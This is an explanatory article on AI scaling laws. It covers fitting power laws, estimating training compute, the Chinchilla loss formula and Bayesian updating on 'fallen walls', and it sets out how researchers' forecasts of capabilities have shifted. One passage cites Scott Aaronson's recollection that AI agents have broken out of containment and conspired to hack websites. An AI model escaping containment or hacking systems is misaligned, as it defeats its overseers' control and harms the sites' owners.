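# Forecasting AI capabilities from scaling trends, and how it changes researchers' view of the field

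## Scaling laws and the steps of a forecast

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training a series of small models, measuring each, and drawing a curve through the results. They can then extend the curve to estimate how a much larger model will perform before it is built. The best-established scaling laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and predict only the average error a model makes when it predicts text. Forecasting what AI will be able to do in some future year takes several more steps, and the evidence behind those steps is uneven.

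### Training a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a token in its data averaged about four characters. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

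Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, sets the model's parameters. Developers feed in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. At every position in the text, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable.

Loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers compute the loss on text kept out of training, so memorizing the training text does not lower it.

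Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text therefore takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, about the top of the range in Kaplan and McCandlish's experiments, takes roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than two million times as many.

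A pretrained model continues text. Much of its ability to answer questions and follow instructions comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score may come from people who pick the better of two answers, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, describes pretraining and reinforcement learning as essentially all there is to training a modern system, and points to straight-line trends in both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, recent gains have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computation when a model is in use.

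Developers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for example, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Loss and benchmark scores are quite different quantities, and much of the difficulty of forecasting is in predicting benchmark scores from loss.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

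Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For loss $L$ and compute $C$ the simplest version is

$$L = aC^{-b}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log L = \log a - b \log C.$$

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope $-b$, provided that both axes of the graph show logarithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a loss of 4.00 and that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10 percent:

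| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Log₁₀ of compute | Log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.602 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 2 | 0.511 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3 | 0.465 |

The last column drops by about 0.046 at every step, which produces the straight line. The loss itself drops by less with each tenfold increase in compute, first by 0.40, then 0.36, then 0.32, so returns diminish severely. Halving the loss would take nearly four million times the original compute. The 10 percent drop invented for this example is close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured for real models.

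Scaling gives poor but steady returns, which makes the laws useful for forecasting because a straight line is easy to extend. The line cannot continue forever, since text is never fully predictable and some loss will remain however large the model. Researchers call this the irreducible loss.

### From 2017 to GPT-3

Researchers had noticed before 2017 that error falls regularly as training data grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested this more broadly, using large datasets for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, drew samples from each dataset, each about twice the size of the last, starting in some cases at 0.1 percent of the whole. For each sample size, they searched for the model size that performed best. The project used roughly 50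 years of processor time.

In all four fields, error followed a power law over a middle range of dataset sizes. With less data, models could do no better than guess. With more, the researchers expected error to reach an irreducible floor, which they had seen only in toy problems. Error fell much more slowly than theory had predicted. Four times the data should have at least halved the error, but for word-level language models it cut the loss by about 9 percent. Better network designs lowered the error without making the power law steeper. This matters for forecasting because it suggests that a trend might survive changes in the underlying technology.

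OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) tracks an input to AI progress, plotting the compute used for well-known results since 2012. The compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a factor of seven. Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Growth has since slowed to fivefold a year for frontier language models, a doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

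A graph of rising compute doesn't show how much the added compute improves a model. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who had recently moved into AI, approached that question naively. People kept saying that big data mattered, and he recalls wanting to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. The resulting experiments covered models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute when the other two were not the bottleneck, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when Kaplan and his colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40.

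"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that researchers still needed to investigate whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model could do.

OpenAI had already seen results improve with size in GPT-2, its 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 could attempt translation and summarization without task-specific training, but did them badly; one of the baselines for its summaries was three sentences picked at random from the article. Brown (2020), in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, explains GPT-3 as a test of three predictions: that loss would keep falling along the trend line, that larger models would learn more from examples in their input, and that lower loss would go with better performance on many tasks. The evidence for these predictions was enough for OpenAI to commit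 another two orders of magnitude of compute. Brown, who led the engineering, gave about a 60 percent chance that the trend would hold, while the physicists were more confident.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and its loss stayed very close to the predicted line. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million parameters up, and ran all eight models on dozens of tests. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. With some examples in its input, GPT-3 answered 71.2 percent of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA, matching the best systems trained specifically for that test under the same conditions. But on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, Brown described its performance as flat, no better than random guessing. The prediction about tasks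 therefore held only with exceptions, which nobody had identified in advance.

Few outsiders were impressed at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the independent writer Gwern recalls a consensus that the paper was a disappointment because the gains in score were moderate and the expense was enormous. Gwern was an early advocate of scaling, so this is not a neutral account.

### The chain from money to dates

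A forecast of capabilities combines the kinds of evidence that this history produced into a series of steps. Money buys chips, and running the chips for months supplies compute. More compute lowers loss, and lower loss goes with higher test scores, which stand in for the abilities people care about. Forecasters then use the growth rates of these quantities to estimate dates. They often skip a step or merge two, but they still rely on what those steps would have established.

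**Money and chips to compute.** The compute used in a past training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the training time and the fraction of their capacity in use. The image classifier AlexNet, from 2012, was trained for five or six days on two graphics processors. Assuming one-third utilization, *AI and compute* estimates that this took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is about 10²⁰ operations); counting the operations directly gives 0.0054. Future runs are harder to estimate because their size depends on spending. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that training compute was growing about fourfold a year while chips improved by only about 35 percent. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic made up some of the difference, but most of it came from higher spending. Sevilla offered only guesses about why the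 growth had been so smooth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This part of a forecast relies on an observed trend in what investors and companies choose to do, and no experiment can show that they will keep choosing it.

The step from compute to loss is by far the best supported in the forecast. In controlled experiments, Kaplan and colleagues varied scale while holding the rest of the training recipe largely fixed, so they could attribute the fall in loss to scale. GPT-3 then tested the curve far outside the range of the original data. However, each fitted formula applies to a particular recipe, and a change such as splitting text into tokens differently alters the constants. The formula also covers only pretraining, not what reinforcement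 learning adds afterwards.

**Loss to test scores.** GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions were built and trained the same way, so comparing their scores is a controlled test of the link between loss and scores. The link holds for most tasks and fails for some. Most forecasts, however, use models released by different companies, which differ in design, data and later training all at once. Their losses are not directly comparable, so forecasters tend to plot scores against compute instead. The resulting correlation is loose. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from Epoch AI, gives an R² of 0.45 for GPQA, meaning that training compute accounts statistically for a little under half of the variation in scores. Not all of that is the effect of compute, since the models with the most compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods.

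Companies often keep their training compute secret, and one way to estimate it is to work backwards from benchmark scores. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch AI did this for Google's Gemini Ultra, and also made an estimate from the hardware Google probably had. The two estimates roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, with a possible error of a factor of five. This is a sensible cross-check, but a graph of scores against compute is partly circular if it includes compute estimates derived from scores.

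No scaling law covers the step from test scores to real abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Forecasters therefore have to judge how well a test represents the job in question. They also can't extrapolate progress on an ability that no benchmark measures, or on which every model so far scores at chance.

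**Growth to dates.** A scaling law does not include time, so even with a good law, forecasters can only get a date by extrapolating the observed growth of the inputs. In the invented example above, reducing the loss from 3.24 to 2.92 takes ten times the compute. That would take 17 months if compute grew fivefold a year, and two and a half years if it grew 2.5-fold. Better methods bring the date forward. Sevilla gave Filan an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Some forecasters avoid tracking these factors separately by plotting ability directly against release dates, using a capability index that combines many benchmarks or the length of task a model can complete. This combines the effects of money, chips and methods in a single trend, which holds only while their combined pace stays the same.

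The supply of AI chips is at least one limit on that pace. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and that this capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year while the runs grew four- to fivefold. At those rates, one run would need every AI chip in the world within roughly five to seven years. Before then, either chip supply has to grow faster or training runs have to grow more slowly.

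## Why foresight changes how researchers see the field

A forecast can be useful without giving a reliable date. If models improve steadily as they grow, a task that defeats this year's model may be easy for next year's, and any list of current failures soon goes out of date. Many researchers have therefore come to judge the field by where its trends lead. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

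1. Performance has improved smoothly as models have gained parameters, data and compute.
2. Scale will keep growing for at least some years.
3. A failure by today's models is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit.
4. Researchers should therefore judge an idea by whether it still helps at larger scale, even if something else works better today.

The argument is weakest when it uses a smooth scaling curve to draw conclusions about a particular failure, because most individual skills have no known scaling law.

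### Why a failure might not last

When a model fails at arithmetic, the reason may be that systems trained to continue text can't learn arithmetic, or that this particular system is too small. Researchers need a series of models of increasing size to tell which, and OpenAI's first three language models form such a series. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that the original GPT could label short texts but generally couldn't write coherent ones, that GPT-2 wrote reasonably well, and that GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks. Their designs hardly differed, but GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as the first GPT. Someone who tried the first GPT and decided that this kind of model would never write a decent paragraph would have been wrong about the method, since larger models with nearly the same design could.

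Benchmarks have a similar history. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a talk from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, includes a plot of how long AI took to match people on successive tests. AI took 17 years, until 2015, to match people on tests released in 1998, and progressively less time on later ones.

The advice to judge ideas by how they scale is slightly older than the scaling laws for language models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew it from seventy years of AI research. Over the few years a research project lasts, the available computation looks fixed, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the subject. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the system built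 on human knowledge.

Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

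Sutton chose examples that support his lesson and doesn't count the general methods that received plenty of computation and still failed. The lesson also relies on the falling price of computation, but most of the recent growth in training runs came from increased spending, which could stop growing much sooner than the price stops falling.

The lesson is hard to apply because a small experiment can make an idea with no future look promising, or a good idea look like a failure. In 2022 Gwern reread years of old papers and found that researchers had abandoned whole topics, including the automated search for better network designs, which had turned out to waste compute compared with enlarging a standard model. The papers with the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data at once, were more painful to reread. The researchers had too little data and compute to make these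 ideas work, and minor adjustments to existing systems performed better. The usual remedy is to train each variant at several sizes and compare the trends in performance. Bowman counts this among the main uses of scaling laws, because it lets developers choose a design without very expensive trial and error.

### Changes of mind

Jared Kaplan started working on AI in about 2018 and has given versions of one talk since 2019. His slides for *Human Level AI by 2030?*, which are undated but probably from 2023 or 2024, show how the talk's title changed. The 2021 version was called "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision", and Kaplan suggests "BUY CANNED GOODS AND TIN FOIL HATS" as the title for the year after the slides.

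The slides describe AI progress as easy because it comes mostly from larger inputs to simple algorithms. Reasoning had been one of Kaplan's biggest doubts, but it began to look tractable once models could work through a problem in writing before answering. Kaplan also calls work on neural networks "actually natural science" and thinks few people have fully absorbed this. On this view, researchers didn't design a trained network's inner workings and can prove very little about them, so they learn about the network by measuring it and looking for regularities, as they would with a gas or a star. According to Kaplan, newcomers from physics have an advantage over established researchers who think like engineers or mathematicians, though he may be biased because he is a physicist himself. Another slide describes AI as a ten-year-old field with almost no quantitative predictions, which would make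 scaling laws an exception in an immature science.

Kaplan takes some objections seriously. One is that text might run short, although video and the rest of the internet hold much more data. The objection Kaplan finds most compelling is that if AI could automate knowledge work within about five years, it should already make up a much larger share of the economy. The last is that Kaplan might be crazy, which the slide calls "a huge source of doubt".

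Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, agrees that precise prediction makes these models unusual, both in the history of software and in modern AI. A team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars and be fairly confident that the result will be valuable, but it can't predict which new skills the model will have. Bowman compares this to "buying a mystery box". For example, OpenAI had released GPT-3 widely several months before researchers found that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

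Gwern, who had started as a skeptic, distinguished a strong and a weak form of the idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In the strong form, researchers need only find a network design that can grow, and training ever larger versions will produce ever more sophisticated behavior. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to Google's DeepMind, a general AI would need enormous scale, but people would also have to invent and tune its parts one at a time.

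Gwern first encountered the strong form of the scaling hypothesis in 2004 and thought it smacked of numerology. Shortly before GPT-3, Gwern still suspected that the curves had started to bend and that scaling beyond about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the curves hadn't bent. "I was wrong and they were right", Gwern wrote of the hypothesis's advocates.

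In the same essay, Gwern acknowledged how little the curves reveal. Extending OpenAI's formula, Gwern calculated that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but didn't know what a model with that loss could do, and knew of nobody who did. Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race among companies, so foreseeing the technology didn't guarantee foreseeing how people would react to it.

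A company whose founders included several authors of the scaling laws made the case more formally. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists five "walls" that had seemed, in 2019, as though they might slow or halt progress:

- multimodality, meaning the ability to handle images and sound as well as text
- logical reasoning
- speed of learning
- transfer of learning from one task to another
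- long-term memory.

According to Anthropic, AI had overcome several expected barriers by 2023, "such as multimodality and logical reasoning", and most people at the company had grown more convinced that rapid progress would continue. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it acknowledged that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed position much later and for a different reason. The page for an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast gives Patel's estimate as a 60 percent chance by 2040 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. For much of 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match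 the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalls that in 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. About two years before writing the essay, Patel had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that knew so much couldn't make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Models now do this routinely in mathematics.

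In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. On this view, it would be naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office jobs. But Patel now thinks AI can achieve more despite this weakness, particularly in AI research, where many problems are well defined and an experiment shows whether an idea works.

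### How much a fallen wall should count

Anthropic's inference from fallen walls can be put into numbers. Take two hypotheses: the trends will continue, or limits are near. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the odds between them:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{trends continue})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{limits are near})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supposed barrier has a 0.9 probability of being overcome within some fixed period if trends continue, and a 0.5 probability if limits are near. Overcoming one barrier multiplies the odds that trends will continue by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Overcoming four independent barriers multiplies them by $1.8^4$, or about 10.5. Someone who began by giving the trends a 20 percent chance of continuing, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at odds of about 2.6 to 1, or 72 percent.

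A wall that survives the period changes the odds much more than one that falls, because the likelihood ratio is then 0.1/0.5, which divides the odds by five. Three falls and one survival would together multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

The tenfold update also assumes that the walls were independent. If all four were instead aspects of one obstacle, they would stand or fall together, so they would count as a single piece of evidence and multiply the odds by only 1.8. If independence and a shared cause are equally likely, the factor is 2.8. The update shrinks because a pessimist can now explain all four falls with one cause, such as a new training method that has since stopped producing gains.

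Picking the walls afterwards weakens the evidence even more. Suppose people had proposed eight walls, and an enthusiast will report four that fell whenever at least four did. If trends continue, the enthusiast will almost certainly have four to report. If limits are near, and each wall falls with probability one half, the chance is still 64 percent. Hearing about four falls therefore multiplies the odds that trends will continue by about 1.6.

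| What lies behind the four falls | Probability if trends continue | Probability if limits are near | Odds multiplied by | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent walls, named in advance | 0.656 | 0.063 | 10.5 | 72% |
| Named in advance, even chance of one shared cause | 0.778 | 0.281 | 2.8 | 41% |
| Named in advance, certainly one shared cause | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.8 | 31% |
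| Independent, but picked afterwards from eight | 0.9996 | 0.637 | 1.6 | 28% |

Anthropic's list falls somewhere between these cases. The company wrote it in 2023 from its memory of 2019. The list names two walls that had fallen and, to the company's credit, three that it didn't claim had fallen. With the invented numbers, two independent falls multiply the odds by about 3.2. If the other three walls had a fair chance to fall and didn't, they would divide the odds by 125 and reverse the conclusion. Whether to count them depends on how long a wall must stand to qualify as a survivor, which Anthropic didn't specify.

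The result also depends on the choice of 0.5. Someone who thinks limits are near may still expect most of the obstacles people talk about today to be overcome before progress stops. If each obstacle has a 0.8 probability of being overcome under that hypothesis, seeing four overcome independently multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

Better evidence comes from limits that skeptics predicted before the result was known. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay posted on LessWrong after GPT-3, predicts that larger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, that they will remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that their reasoning will achieve little. Progress in mathematics has since strongly contradicted these predictions. Since a skeptic chose the test, the result deserves nearly its full weight as evidence.

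In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an informal version. He recalls what skeptical colleagues would have said twenty years earlier about when to start worrying. They would have waited for AI agents to break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and for AI to solve major problems in mathematics, even the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson is exasperated by people who respond to each event by saying that nobody had ever doubted it, and then name something else that would change their minds. This is the enthusiast's error in reverse, since a skeptic who quietly replaces every failed test never has to update. However, Aaronson's account is a recollection, and his colleagues' exact predictions aren't on record.

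Published lists of predictions that include the failed ones are a better safeguard for either side. Gwern published one in 2022 and later annotated it. The worst error, according to Gwern, was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT appeared within months, and those companies panicked and gave the public direct access to their models.

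### What the laws leave out

In *AI scaling myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an early step in the argument. They accept that next-word prediction improves with striking regularity, but they object that users care about new abilities instead, and that no law describes when those will appear. Larger models have brought new abilities so far, but that doesn't guarantee that the next model will.

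Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that the trend might end because language models may learn only tasks that their training data represents in some form. If so, adding data will stop helping once the data covers every task it ever will. They called the evidence incomplete but leaned towards this view, partly because models did poorly on tests of how efficiently they could learn unfamiliar skills.

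Training data might also run short. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that transcribing all of YouTube, as people had suggested, would yield far less text than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used for Llama 3. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but most of it has little or no usable speech. They doubted that text written by models could fill the gap, except in areas where a system can generate and check its own practice material, most clearly games and possibly computer programming.

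Narayanan and Kapoor's most general point is that the "trendline itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau." Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then stopped in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that increasing them further was too costly and mostly pointless. Aircraft speeds leveled off in the 1970s, largely because the market came to prefer fuel efficiency. Both limits were commercial decisions that an engineer wouldn't have predicted from the curve. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and they saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

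Parts of this argument have held up well. Scaling laws still describe loss, and forecasters still have no equivalent law for abilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for self-generated practice was more important than they expected. Much of the later progress came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning can use the result.

Models have now settled problems on which leading mathematicians had spent decades, which is strong evidence against the doubt about unfamiliar tasks. A proof that no mathematician had found can't have been in the training data, although the ideas it combines may have been. Patel describes much of the recent progress as searching across fields for ideas that fit together, so a defender of the 2024 essay could say that models still recombine what they have read. But if recombination can solve such problems,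 very little remains of the limit that the essay described. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's narrower and, for now, more defensible doubt, that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

Training compute kept rising, as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected it to for a while even if models stopped getting bigger. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about ten times as much compute as training Gemini Ultra. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about "scaling alone" is hard to judge because no leading company tried it. Companies expanded training, but they also added far more reinforcement learning and used more computation for each answer. The claim looks weak if all of this counts as scaling, though the companies' change of direction may support it if scaling means only pretraining.

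Narayanan and Kapoor have since shifted their argument to how quickly AI will transform society. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and still count as "normal" in their sense, and contrasts this with the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on how far it could improve itself. They argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how quickly society is transformed. A person can accept the whole argument from foresight and still agree with them, because that argument is about what models will be able to do, not how quickly people will use them.

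### The same trends and a later date

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) argues against judging AI by its current abilities, despite expecting full automation later than many who make the same case. The essay reviews earlier forecasts that were based on the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules covering every contingency. Deep learning proved this assumption wrong within a decade. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities that stood out nine years later.

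Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the roughly 20 percent of work that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23 percent of it would be worth the cost. That leaves 4.6 percent of work, on which AI would save about 15 percent of costs. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for slightly better versions of existing language models, but it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do during those ten years.

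Erdil trusts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence. When every model scores near zero on a task, a straight line through the scores might put success decades or centuries away, and such forecasts have repeatedly been wrong. Erdil prefers to ask what such a task requires, taking the human brain as proof that it can be done.

The brain performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. A person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations. The largest training runs had passed that amount by about 2023. Computers can therefore match the brain's computation and, for most tasks, the amount of data it learns from, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found. Judging from physics, evolution used fewer than $10^{45}$ operations to find it, while AI research had used between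 $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ in total.

Erdil assumes that the discovery is equally likely to come within any tenfold increase in that total, and expects a thousandfold increase by 2030. That is three of the fifteen tenfold steps between $10^{30}$ and $10^{45}$, which gives a 20 percent chance. Halving it to allow for errors in the model leaves a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks this is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood, for which there is no direct evidence. But it shows that researchers can reject present abilities as a guide and still not expect human-level AI within five years.

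Erdil's predicted dates have since moved earlier. The opening chapter of Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". By November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an explosive acceleration of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 percent.

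Kokotajlo and Erdil have watched the same models improve, but they differ mainly over what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips and human-made data stayed roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find so many better methods that progress accelerates greatly, probably starting in 2027. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this feedback loop to continue for many orders of magnitude. Erdil, whose forecast date is later, therefore expects progress to stay closer to its past dependence on growing inputs, while Kokotajlo's earlier date requires a sharp upward break from the trend.

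Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

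## Predicting a model's loss before it is trained

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to choose its size and the amount of training text beforehand. They base the choice on a scaling law fitted to cheaper runs, which also gives them an estimate of the final loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and record the final loss of each.
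2. Fit a formula that relates loss to parameters and data.
3. Use the formula to find the split of compute between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss.
4. Put the numbers for the planned run into the formula. That run may use thousands of times more compute than any run in step 1.

The procedure relies on the large model being a bigger version of the small ones. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that the models used to fit a scaling law typically share the same architecture and mixture of training data.

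### A formula with three terms

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

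$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, which would remain even after perfect training on unlimited text. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for limited training, since the model sees only $D$ tokens and training adjusts its parameters a limited number of times. Using ten times as many parameters divides the parameter penalty by $10^{0.34}$, or about 2.2, while using ten times as much text divides the data penalty by about 1.9.

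Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so doubling the parameters on a fixed budget means halving the text. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the condition for the best split:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \quad \text{and} \quad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

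At the best split, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1 percent more text. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, both exponents would be 0.5, and a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the split in two ways without the formula. They followed many models through training and picked the one with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. For every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text. The exponent for model size was 0.50 from the training curves, 0.49 from the fixed budgets and 0.46 from the formula. Parameters and text should therefore grow roughly in proportion, at about 20 tokens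 per parameter.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. By the new estimates, the best model for the same compute would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection of text. This was the only comparison at that scale, and the team warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have included some of the test text.

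The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

### What a hundred times the compute buys

For Chinchilla, the published constants give a parameter penalty of $406.4/(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34} = 0.083$ and a data penalty of $410.7/(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28} = 0.163$. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a total predicted loss of 1.937. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take 100 times the compute and have a predicted loss of 1.814, about 0.12 lower.

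The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated them in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have access to the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a graph by reading the position and color of each dot. Their fit has $E = 1.817$, $A = 482.0$, $B = 2085.4$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$, and it lowers the predicted gain to about 0.09.

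| Model | Constants | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Published | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | Published | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text | Published | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
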